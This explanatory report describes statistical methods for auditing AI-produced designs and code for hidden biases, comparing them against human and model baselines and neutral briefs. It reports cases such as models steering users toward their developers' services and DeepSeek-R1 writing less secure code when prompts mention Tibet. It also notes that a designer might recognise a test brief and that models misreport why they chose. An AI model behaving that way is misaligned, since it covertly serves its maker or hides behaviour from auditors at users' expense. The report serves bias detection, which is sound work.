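All these methods find large differences more easily than small ones. The thickness tilt of 0.05 millimetres corresponds to an AUC of only 0.528. By Pope and colleagues' planning formula, an 80% chance of confirming this difference would require about 2,600 blind judgements, even if the scoring model read every thickness perfectly.

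The search is an even bigger obstacle. In about 38% of samples of 20 brackets from each side, the AI system's plates would have the lower average thickness, so a model given only those 40 brackets could easily report the tilt backwards. Kempf and colleagues' method uses every pair, but it discards a group of differences unless at least 65% of them point to the same model. If the AI system and the engineers chose materials independently, the AI system's bracket would be the aluminium one in only 53% of the pairs with different materials, so the method would discard the material tilt.

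Image searches have the same weakness. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) swapped images between two sets to make them more alike. Accuracy held up fairly well while the feature that distinguished the sets was at least 50 percentage points more common in one of them, but fell towards zero as the gap shrank further. The material tilt is only 3 points. To find small tilts, an auditor should therefore have a program measure as many properties as possible on every design in the search part, and use language models mainly to suggest what to measure.

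A search can also fail because the briefs never bring out the difference. Kempf and colleagues included a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. Both search methods missed this assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the trained model showed no clear difference from the original. The judging model also treated nearly identical advice "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one response but not in another.

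The searching model may also share the designer's blind spots, just as an AI reviewer built on the same model would. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared how ten coding agents worked and found that models from similar release periods behaved most alike, as did models trained on one another's output. Similar habits do not prove that two models overlook the same things, but they are a good reason to choose a searching model from a different family.

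It is safer still to use several models. In one of the recipe experiments by Madras and colleagues, a Claude agent found 4.9 true patterns per run in a Gemini model's output, while a Gemini agent found 0.9. With a different search method, the Gemini agent found 4.3 and the Claude agent 2.4. An auditor can pool the candidates from several models and from human engineers, then test them all on the confirmation part. Even then, a search that finds no differences does not show that none exist. To check whether the search can detect a bias, the auditor can plant a known one in a copy of the search part, for instance by replacing some steel brackets with aluminium ones, and see whether the search finds it.

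### Drawings, code and simulations

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on short texts, so an auditor has to adapt them to designs. For drawings, the closest existing method is the one in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). A language model proposes differences from small samples, and an image model then scores every image in both sets against each proposal. *RadDiff* (2026), which applies this approach to medical scans, still samples only 20 images from each set, because no existing model could reliably compare thousands at once.

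Truetsch and colleagues got more useful comparisons of street scenes by cropping the images to one object at a time, such as a single pedestrian. An auditor could do the same with each bolt hole or weld. The scoring step usually includes the images that suggested the difference, so the auditor should hold some drawings back from scoring to confirm the result. When Truetsch and colleagues shuffled two sets completely, so that the original difference no longer existed, a version that proposed and ranked differences in one step still described that difference in 35% of cases. Image models are poor at measuring differences of 0.05 millimetres, so the auditor should take dimensions from the design file.

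Code repositories are too long for methods built for short texts. Pope and colleagues cut responses off at 112 tokens, and the tool that Jiang and colleagues used accepts up to 2,048. A program therefore has to reduce each repository to features that an auditor can compare, such as its packages, licences and default settings. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, similarly used a program to turn the raw logs of 143,209 coding-agent runs into actions such as searching, editing and testing. They checked the program against the consensus of six models on 500 events. Agents with similar success rates still differed substantially in how they explored, changed and checked code. These logs describe how an agent worked, so auditing the finished code requires a separate set of features.

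Simulations produce numbers, which a program can compare directly. The auditor would run every design from both sides through the same conditions, including some that the acceptance criteria don't cover, and record the results in a table with the same columns for every design. For a bracket, the columns might be the highest stress, where it occurs and the lowest frequency at which the bracket vibrates. A language model could suggest more columns based on the search part. Both sides need the same simulation settings, because a difference in settings would look like a bias in the designs.

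## Comparing with human designers and with other models

The AI system in the bracket example uses aluminium 53% of the time and the engineers 50%, so the audit reports a tilt of three percentage points. But the engineers may have a lean of their own. Perhaps the company has always bought aluminium, and they draw what they know. Let n be the share of aluminium that a designer with no preference would choose for the same briefs, a the AI system's share and b the engineers' share. Then

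a − b = (a − n) − (b − n),

which is the AI system's own tilt minus the engineers' tilt.

The auditor can measure a and b, but usually nobody knows n. If n is 45%, the AI system leans 8 points towards aluminium and the engineers lean 5. Those 5 points are a *shared tilt*, a lean that comparing the audited designer with the baseline cannot show because both have it. If n is 55%, both lean towards steel, the AI system by 2 points and the engineers by 5. The difference between a and b is 3 points in both cases.

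That is enough for many purposes. A manufacturer that replaced its engineers with the AI system can read the three-point difference as the effect of the change on its aluminium orders, whether or not the engineers were neutral. But this reading is valid only if the engineers and the AI system did the same job under the same conditions.

### Matched briefs, equal tools and blind measurement

*Matched briefs* are the same briefs given to the audited designer and the baseline designers. If the briefs differ, their effect on the designs can be mistaken for a difference between the designers, or can hide a real one.

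Suppose that some pumps stand indoors and others by the sea. The engineers use aluminium for 70% of indoor brackets and 30% of seaside ones. The AI system uses it for 73% and 33%, so it leans three points towards aluminium in both places. The engineers get equal numbers of each, which brings their total to 50%. If the AI system gets 40% indoor briefs and 60% seaside ones, its total is

0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 33% = 49%,

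and it seems to lean towards steel.

With matched briefs, the auditor compares the two sides on each brief and then averages the differences:

tilt = (1/B) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where B is the number of briefs, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two sides' shares of aluminium brackets for brief i. A brief that produced 50 brackets then counts no more than a brief that produced one.

Both sides of the comparison also need the same parts catalogue, price list, software and example designs. Catal and colleagues tested whether models favour their developers' services, and ran the same models in two agent programs (software that lets a model use tools and write files). When Amazon's Nova Pro worked from plain-language instructions, its lean towards Amazon's services was 51.0 percentage points in one program and 26.2 in the other. An auditor who ran the audited model in one program and the baseline models in the other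 could therefore create or hide a difference of about 25 percentage points.

The order of the options also affects the choice. When the agents received a list of suitable services, they chose their own company's service 67.3% of the time if it came first and 30.2% if it came last. Both sides should therefore see the same list in the same order for each brief, and the order should vary between briefs.

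Budgets are harder to equalise, because people are slower and more expensive than models. The auditor can at least fix how many drafts each side may make and who chooses among them. Otherwise, an engineer might choose from five drafts while an AI system submits its first.

Finally, whoever measures the designs should not know who made them. The auditor first has to remove names and signatures, including any that only a program would detect. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) sorted later changes to AI-written and human code by searching for keywords in the notes that accompany each change. One keyword for testing and security work was "auth". When matches inside longer words counted, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents add to their notes, and testing and security seemed to account for 29.7% of the changes to agent code and 18.8% of the changes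 to human code. When only whole words counted, the figures were 3.9% and 3.5%.

### Code written by agents and by people

Few studies have given people and AI systems the same design briefs. In 2024, researchers compared 4,000 design concepts from language models with crowdsourced ones, but those models are so out of date that the comparison is now only of historical interest. Much larger comparisons come from public software projects, where people and coding agents both submit *pull requests*, proposed code changes that the project's maintainers merge or reject. Several 2026 studies used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, and their findings seem to contradict each other.

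Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, followed the functions and classes (named units of code) that pull requests added in three programming languages. Projects later removed 7.33% of the 7,338 that agents added and 4.10% of the 8,089 that people added. Among the removed code, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. These medians exclude the more than 90% of agents' additions that projects did not remove, so they don't show that agent code is generally short-lived.

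The two groups also did different work. Documentation and tests were the agents' third and fourth most common tasks, while people did more routine upkeep and work on build systems. Pham and Ghaleb think this helps explain the early removals. They pooled all the projects, so if agents are popular in projects that change quickly, that alone would make agent code look short-lived. Nearly two thirds of the agent pull requests came from Codex, which OpenAI released in mid-May 2025, and the agent data end in July. That left little time to observe late removals, which probably lowered the agents' median.

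Rahman and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, and compared agent code only with human code in the same project. By then, 28.0% of the agents' lines had changed, against 34.5% of the human lines. The *hazard ratio* was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that at any given time an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change than a human's. This estimate gives every pull request the same weight, however many lines it adds. When every line counted equally instead, the ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the difference could be due to chance.

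In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) cite the finding that agent code changes less often, but their own results are less favourable to the agents. They counted how often a later pull request fixed a problem that an earlier one had introduced. Over the same period, 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of people's received such a fix within 30 days. In the 218 projects with pull requests from both, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

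Agent code could need more bug fixes and still change less overall, because most changes to a line of code are not bug fixes. Programmers also add features, rename things and delete what they no longer need, while a serious bug fix may change only one line.

### How the choices decide the answer

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such decisions matter. They ran 88 analyses of the pull requests from their earlier study, varying nine of these decisions, including how to follow a line when the code around it moves, which files to leave out, and whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests. For agents that a developer supervises, mainly GitHub Copilot, agent code changed less often than human code in 42 of 44 estimates, though many of these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

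For Devin, an agent that takes over whole tasks, the direction of the result depended on the counting method. Its hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted once, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every block of consecutive lines did. This was largely due to a single pull request that added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's code in the data. Only 4.8% of those lines changed. Without that pull request, the ratio per line rises from 0.90 to 1.42, but the uncertainty is too large for either figure to be clearly different from 1.

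The choice of files had an even larger effect. Projects often store copies of other people's code and replace a whole file when a new version comes out. In these data, 96% of the lines in such copies came from human pull requests, and most of them came from one file. Including these lines made human code seem to change almost three times as often as agent code.

Projects differ from one another at least as much as designers do. In one project, 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines changed, against 93.2% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%. Devin's ratio is 0.90 across all projects, 0.62 across only the 31 projects that contain both Devin's code and human code, and 1.06 when the two are compared within each of those 31 projects.

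Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data. They reproduced the direction of several results, but each of these results changed when they changed one decision. Pham and Ghaleb's study was not among the five, so nobody has tested in this way how much of the gap between 3 and 34 days would remain with a closer match.

### What a fair match needs

An auditor who has only old designs can compare within groups that share a project, a type of task and a period, though each extra condition leaves fewer designs to compare. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same project and task type and found a hazard ratio of 0.87 for all agents, close to the original 0.83, so the mix of tasks explained little of the difference. When they matched on project and month instead, the ratio for the supervised agents was 0.96, but only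 128 of 657 groups contained both agent and human code, and the interval ran from 0.74 to 1.24.

The auditor should match designs on things that were settled before the designer started, such as the load, the site and the date of the order. Matching on features the designer chose can hide bias. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) found that merged pull requests by agents and people differed greatly in the number of commits (saved steps) and moderately in the number of files touched and lines deleted. Those differences come partly from the tasks and partly from the designer's own choices. Similarly, if an AI system tends to make small brackets out of aluminium, comparing only brackets of equal size could remove part of the bias from the comparison.

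The labels that identify work as human or AI-generated also need checking. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents in AIDev. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had done all the substantive work in 6.2%. Code labeled as human may also include AI work, because people don't always mark code that an AI system helped them write. If engineers start from the AI system's drafts, their designs are not a separate baseline.

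Reviewers can also distort the comparison. In the data that Pham and Ghaleb used, maintainers merged 76.80% of agents' pull requests and 82.82% of people's, and studies of merged code leave out the rest. If reviewers reject steel brackets more often when they come from an AI than from a person, the AI's approved brackets will show a tilt away from steel that the AI did not have. It is better to measure every design that meets the acceptance criteria, including those that reviewers later rejected for other reasons.

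Commissioning new designs from matched briefs avoids most of these problems. For the brackets, the auditor could draw briefs at random from recent orders, give each to the AI system and to several engineers working without AI, and measure the results blind. With only one engineer, that person's habits would be mistaken for the human standard. This costs far more than analysing old pull requests, so an auditor might first use old designs to see which properties look promising, then pay for new designs to test only those.

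### Other models as the baseline

Other AI models can work through thousands of matched briefs with the same tools at little cost. *VIBench*, the benchmark by Catal and colleagues, is the most complete example of this kind of comparison. The researchers audited ten models, two linked to each of Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. They counted Microsoft's services with OpenAI's because the two companies are partners. The baseline was three control models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, whose makers had no known ties to any of the services under test.

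Each of the 20 scenarios is a job that calls for an outside service, such as translating text, storing files or monitoring a server, and several companies offer a documented service for it. Each scenario has four tasks, each written in three forms: a plain description, a piece of code with gaps to fill, and a description with a list of suitable services. Each model answered every version five times, so the 13 models produced 15,600 pieces of code.

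In the second part, ten of the models (seven audited models and the three controls) worked as agents and built 2,000 small projects of ten files each. Four files matched the four single tasks, two contained shared helper code, and the last four did jobs that needed other kinds of service. In the messaging scenario, for instance, these last four summarised messages, checked them for unsafe content, translated them and stored them.

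A program looked for the companies whose services each output used. An output that used one company's service counted as 1 for that company, and an output that used k companies counted as 1/k for each. For model m and scenario s, let pₘₛ be the average score of the model's own company in the model's outputs, and cₛ the average score of the same company in the controls' outputs. The estimate is

tilt = Σ wₛ (pₘₛ − cₛ),

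where wₛ is the share of the model's outputs that came from scenario s.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google's services in 47.0% of its single outputs. The controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, or 28.2% on average, and the difference is 18.8 points. In the agent projects, the figures for the four matching files were 71.4% and 32.2%, a difference of 39.2 points. The full results, in percentage points, were:

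| Model | Own company | Single outputs | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI and Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI and Microsoft | +0.5 (could be chance) | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
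| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (could be chance) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

Six of the ten models leaned towards their own company in single outputs, but two leaned significantly away from it. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services in 11.8% of its outputs and Google's in 44.7%. An audit that tested only for favouritism would have missed this. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used IBM's services in only 3.2% of its single outputs, but that was roughly 16 times the rate in the controls.

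The results differ greatly between types of brief, which the averages don't show. In single outputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned 30.9 points towards Google when given only a plain description, but showed no clear lean when given a list of suitable services. Qwen3 Coder Flash showed the opposite pattern, with no lean without the list and a lean of 9.2 points with it. An auditor should therefore use the types of brief that the designer receives in practice, in realistic proportions.

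### How certain the VIBench results are

Five answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Catal and colleagues allowed for this with a *clustered bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of outputs:

1. Draw prompts at random from the original set until the new set is just as large. The same prompt can come up more than once, and its five answers always stay together.
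2. Recalculate the tilt on the new set, including the controls' average.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the agent projects, the researchers drew whole projects, keeping each project's files together. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.9 to 23.5 points for single outputs and 33.7 to 44.4 points for agent projects. The researchers then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because they were testing many models.

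The choice of group can greatly change the width of the intervals. In the pull-request data, Rahman and colleagues found that treating Devin's lines as independent, instead of grouping them by project, made the intervals about 50 times too narrow. In VIBench, prompts from the same scenario count as independent, though a model that picks Google for one storage task will probably pick it for the next. Resampling whole scenarios would probably give wider intervals.

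The intervals also treat the three controls as fixed, though they are quite different from one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lean in single outputs would be 13.3 points with Mistral's model as the only control and 28.1 points with xAI's Grok. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lean changes sign depending on the control. It used Google's services less often than the three controls did on average, but about 5 points more often than Grok did. Large differences among the baseline designers also limit the power of an audit. An auditor should report the result against each control separately as well as against their average.

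### From the first file to the later ones

The researchers also used the agent projects to test whether an early choice carries over to later files. In projects where the first file used the model's own company, they measured how often that company's services appeared in the four later files. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first file used Google in 149 of 197 projects, and Google's share of the later files in those projects was 90.3%. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the first file used OpenAI or Microsoft in 81 of 198 projects, and their share of the later files was 79.3%. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the share was 77.8%, but this is based on only nine projects, with an interval of 44.4% to 100%.

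The later files did different jobs, so the brief did not require the model to stay with one company. However, this measure does not subtract a baseline, so a model that usually chose Google for every kind of job would score highly even if its first choice had no influence on the others. To separate that influence from a general preference for Google, an auditor would have to compare these projects with ones in which the first file used a different company, or randomly assign the first file's service.

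Ten files from one project are not ten independent decisions, and neither are the brackets that the AI system designed for one customer in a single session.

Catal and colleagues list several other limits. The benchmark covers one programming language and 20 scenarios. The competing services differ in popularity and maturity, and they don't always do exactly the same thing. The controls can only partly correct for these differences. The program recognises a company by visible signs such as package names and web addresses, so it can miss indirect dependence. Business ties can also change, as the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft did during the study.

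### When the baseline leans the same way

Google's models and the controls all chose Google's service in VIBench's messaging task. They may share a bias toward that service, or it may be the best fit for the task. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

Most evidence on how alike models are in general comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

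Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after the researchers controlled for other features such as accuracy. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Strong models used as a baseline may therefore share more of the audited designer's habits.

Two later studies used questions with numerical answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites a 2014 paper for the typical range among human forecasters, which is 0.1 to 0.3.

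The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasters' opinions have nothing in common. The human figure also comes from other research, not from people who answered these 568 questions.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 freely downloadable models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. All the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers removed this shared tendency and limited the influence of extreme answers, the models' errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family were not noticeably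 more alike than others.

The direction of the errors matters even more for an audit. All 15 models overestimated on average, though for five of them the bias could be due to chance. Combining the 15 models did not reduce the average bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size.

### Why more models do not help

A shared tilt behaves in the same way. Suppose that every model has the tilt s in common and a further tilt of its own, which is d for the audited model and dⱼ for baseline model j. With M baseline models, the comparison measures

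(s + d) − (1/M) Σ (s + dⱼ) = d − (1/M) Σ dⱼ.

Adding baseline models makes the last term steadier, because their individual quirks tend to cancel. It doesn't help estimate s, which has dropped out of the equation.

A second baseline, taken from other models, can recover part of it. If three other models use aluminium for 52% of the brackets on average, the audited system is one point above them and three points above the engineers. The remaining two points are a lean towards aluminium, relative to the engineers, that the AI models share.

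People and models can also share a bias, since models learn from what people have made. Spiro found a hint of this in the forecasts. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters were most biased on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. But the correlation is based on only five topics, and the pattern disappeared among the 60 questions resolved later.

### From wrong answers to design choices

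These error rates are only indirect evidence about design. Models may get the same question wrong because it is hard, misleading or wrongly marked. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the answer key for 5.5% of their questions. A choice between aluminium and steel has no right answer if both pass the tests, and two models could fail the same physics questions and still prefer different metals.

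A correlation can also miss a shared bias, because the calculation first subtracts each model's average. If two models both use three points more aluminium than they should on every brief, their correlation is no higher than if neither did. Average errors in the same direction, as in the rough estimates, are closer to what an auditor needs to know.

Studies of the designs themselves give more direct evidence. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, four coding agents preferred the same option for each of six equally acceptable coding choices. In Design Creativity Bench, two models' screens resembled each other more than a model's screen resembled a person's. These studies cover small web applications and app screens, so how much bias models share in bracket designs is unknown until someone measures it. The safest approach is to give some of the matched briefs to several other models and several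 engineers, and to report the comparisons with models and with engineers separately.

A model that labels designs should also come from a different company than the model that produced them. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

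The main kinds of outside baseline compare as follows:

| Baseline | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on matched briefs | How the portfolio differs from what people would have designed | Leans that people and the designer share, and the influence of any AI tools the engineers used |
| Existing human designs, matched afterwards | Large differences in real use, including effects that take months to appear | Differences between the briefs that nobody recorded |
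| One other model | Differences between the two models, at low cost | Which of the two has the tilt, and any lean they share |
| Several models with no stake in the property | Whether the designer favours its maker or a partner more than they do | Leans common to AI models, however many the auditor adds |
| Engineers and several models together | Whether a lean belongs to one designer or to AI models in general | Leans that people and models share |
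| Market shares | Very large gaps, when no comparable designs exist | Whether the options that sell best suit these briefs |

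## Testing a designer against itself, without an outside baseline

Comparing the AI system with engineers or other models cannot reveal a bias they all share, because nobody knows how often a designer with no preference would choose aluminium. The auditor can instead write a brief for which the unbiased rate is known. For example, a designer with no preference would pick each of two identical bolts half the time. The auditor can also give the same designer the same brief twice, changing one detail that should make no difference, and see whether the designs change.

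### Scores that mean nothing

The first idea comes from research on optimisation algorithms, programs that search for the best design by scoring many candidates and concentrating on those that score well. For a bracket, a candidate might be a plate thickness and a hole spacing. Some algorithms tend to end up at certain values, such as the middle of the permitted range, whatever the scores are. Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2015), in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms*, call this *structural bias* and compare it to a tilted pinball machine, where the player still affects the ball's path but the ball keeps rolling to the lower side.

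On an ordinary problem, structural bias is hard to see because good scores also draw an algorithm to particular places. Kononova and colleagues therefore used a function, f₀, whose scores carry no information. Each of a design's D dimensions runs from 0 to 1, and

f₀: [0, 1]ᴰ → [0, 1], where f₀(x) is a random number between 0 and 1 for every design x.

*Is there Anisotropy in Structural Bias?* (2021) points out that the function draws a new number at every evaluation, even if the algorithm returns to the same design.

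Suppose that an algorithm simply tries N designs, picked evenly and independently from the whole range. Each has the same chance, 1/N, of getting the best score. The probability that the best design lies in some region A is then

Σ (1/N) × P(design i lies in A) = P(a single random design lies in A),

so over many runs the best designs are spread evenly too. A real algorithm chooses later designs on the basis of earlier scores, but on f₀ those scores are noise. If its best designs still pile up somewhere, the algorithm itself is the cause.

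The cause can be mundane. If plates may be 4 to 10 millimetres thick and the algorithm proposes 3.7, some programs raise it to the 4-millimetre limit, so plates of exactly 4 millimetres appear far too often.

### Testing for an even spread

To measure the pile-up, an auditor can divide the range into equal bins and calculate

relative bin size = designs in the bin / (all designs / number of bins).

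With 1,000 final designs and 20 bins, an even spread puts about 50 in each bin. A bin with 83 designs has a relative size of 1.66.

Chance also makes bins uneven, so researchers use significance tests too. The Anderson–Darling test compares the sorted results with an even spread and gives extra weight to the ends of the range. *Is there Anisotropy in Structural Bias?* uses it because it had more power than two common alternatives in simulations. But no single test is good at finding every kind of bias. In *Deep-BIAS*, Van Stein, Caraffini and colleagues (2023) report that individual tests did poorly across a wide variety of algorithms with only 100 runs of each. The best results came with 600 runs, but some kinds of bias still went undetected.

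The BIAS toolbox, a free software package, therefore combines 39 tests. If they indicate a bias, a machine-learning model classifies it, such as a pull towards the centre or the limits, or *discretisation*, where the results fall on only a few values. Van Stein and colleagues replaced the tests with a neural network, which missed fewer biases in artificial data but raised slightly more false alarms. They found various biases among 336 algorithms, especially a pull towards the centre and discretisation. The toolbox and the network often classified the bias differently, so the classification is less reliable than the detection.

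### Two goals at once

Most designs have more than one goal. A bracket should be both cheap and strong, and an algorithm with two such goals returns a set of compromises, which are the designs that no other design matches or beats on both. *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (Kudela, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. It introduces 11 problems in which the scores are still unrelated to the design, but most of which force a trade-off. New problems were needed because the goals would hardly conflict if f₀ were used for both. In a sample of 10,000 random designs, the number of best compromises ranges from about 10 to all 10,000, depending on the problem.

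They ran each of 120 algorithms from one software package 100 times on each problem, with 30,000 evaluations per run, for designs with 2 and 10 dimensions. Many algorithms were close to unbiased, but others favoured the limits, the centre or both. The pull towards the limits varied more, and the researchers suspect this is because the package moves invalid designs to the nearest limit. Biases were more visible on problems with more best compromises, while the shape of the trade-off made little difference. The results apply only to this package's versions of the algorithms, with default settings.

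One algorithm, NNIA, was nearly unbiased across runs even though the designs within each run were tightly clustered. An auditor who looked at only one run would have mistaken its cluster for a bias. The same could happen with an AI system that settles on one style of bracket per session, so each test design should come from a new session.

### A neutral brief for brackets

An auditor can't replace an AI system's idea of a good bracket with random scores. The closest equivalent is a *neutral brief*, one built so that nothing in it favours one option over another. Two makes of bolt are a good subject:

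1. Give both makes the same specification, price, stock level and delivery time, in the same words.
2. Write a version of the brief for every combination of name, part number and position in the list.
3. Use each version equally often, in a new session each time.
4. Count the choices separately for each position.

Suppose the AI system picks bolts from its developer's partner 80% of the time when they come first and 30% when they come second. The average is 55%, so the system favors the partner by five percentage points. It also has a much larger preference for whatever comes first.

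Such order effects are common. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models choosing between identical software tools picked the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. Given two neutral descriptions, Claude instead favored the second tool, picking the first in only 21% of trials. Replacing letter labels with meaningless codes did not remove the effect in *When the Judge Acts* (2026), where a Qwen model still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% expected by chance.

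Averaging over positions removes the order effect from the estimate, but it can also hide how the designer chooses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) notes that an AI shopper that always takes the first product will choose each product half the time if the order alternates. It then looks indifferent to the names, even though they never had a chance to influence its choice. The auditor therefore needs separate counts for each order.

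### When equal options are not equal

Swapping suppliers' names works as a test for bolts because two companies can sell the same bolt. Comparing aluminium with steel is much more difficult. A brief could give them identical weights, strengths and prices, but the AI system has learned that aluminium is lighter and may rely on that instead of the brief. If the auditor calls them "alloy K" and "alloy R", the options are equal, but the test no longer concerns aluminium. Even with bolts, a well-known name may suggest better quality or an easier warranty claim, which is a sensible reason to prefer it. To account for this, the auditor can compare the name of the developer's partner with those of several equally well-known competitors that have no ties to the developer.

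A consistent preference on a neutral brief may also be a harmless habit. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. A coin flip came up heads 85% of the time. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which averaged over both positions, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "moon" and Gemini 2.5 Pro the word "sun". *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that models which claimed to choose at random usually favoured the same option after the order changed, so a model's own account of its choice is unreliable too. A steady preference for one make of bolt would still move orders to that supplier, but it would be weak evidence that anyone had planned it.

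The biggest limitation is that real briefs rarely produce exact ties. In *Advertising to Agents*, one model's 72-point order effect fell to zero when only one tool could do the job. Optimisation researchers have a similar problem. *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024) found that algorithms that favoured the limits when run on f₀ could struggle when the best design lay at a limit, and did better when it lay in the centre. Kudela and colleagues also warn that a specialised algorithm may not behave sensibly on a random problem it was never meant to solve. An AI designer might also recognise an artificial brief as a test. A bias on neutral briefs is therefore a reason to check real work for the same bias, but finding none doesn't show that the designer is unbiased.

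### Changing a detail that should not matter

The auditor can stay closer to real work by taking an ordinary brief and changing something irrelevant, such as the customer's name. Let n again be the no-preference share of aluminium, t the AI system's usual tilt and c the extra lean that the new name causes. The comparison gives

(n + t + c) − (n + t) = c.

The auditor doesn't need to know n, and c can appear even if every available designer reacts to the name in the same way. But t also drops out. If the AI system favours aluminium by eight points for every customer and by two more for this one, the test detects only the extra two points.

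Changing a task can reveal a constant bias if the change moves the right answer but leaves the task equally hard. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) tested 90 published optimisation methods this way. On many standard test problems, the best solution lies at or near the centre of the range, which favours methods biased towards the centre. Kůdela shifted each problem by 10% of its range and compared the errors before and after. For 47 of the 90 methods, the typical error grew more than tenfold. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (Ambrosini, 2026), shifting and rotating the test problems reversed the rank of one of these 47 methods, Harris hawks optimisation.

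For the bolts, the auditor could alternate which brand is slightly cheaper. If the AI system picks the partner's bolts 97% of the time when they are cheaper, but the competitor's only 85% of the time when those are cheaper, it favors the partner. This test works only where the auditor knows the right answer.

### DeepSeek and the word "Tibet"

The best-known test of how irrelevant details in a prompt affect AI-written code is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. It examined DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and combined each with 121 versions of the model's general instructions. Most versions named a client, a place or a political group, for example "for an industrial control system based in Tibet".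 CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

Without such details in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%. It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

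The report gives no p-values and doesn't name the statistical test, but the sample sizes allow a rough check. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five times each). If the programs are independent, a difference between 19% and 27.2% has a p-value of about 0.03. CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, and if none had any effect, about six would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a lone finding among 120 would need a p-value of about 0.0004 to count as significant.

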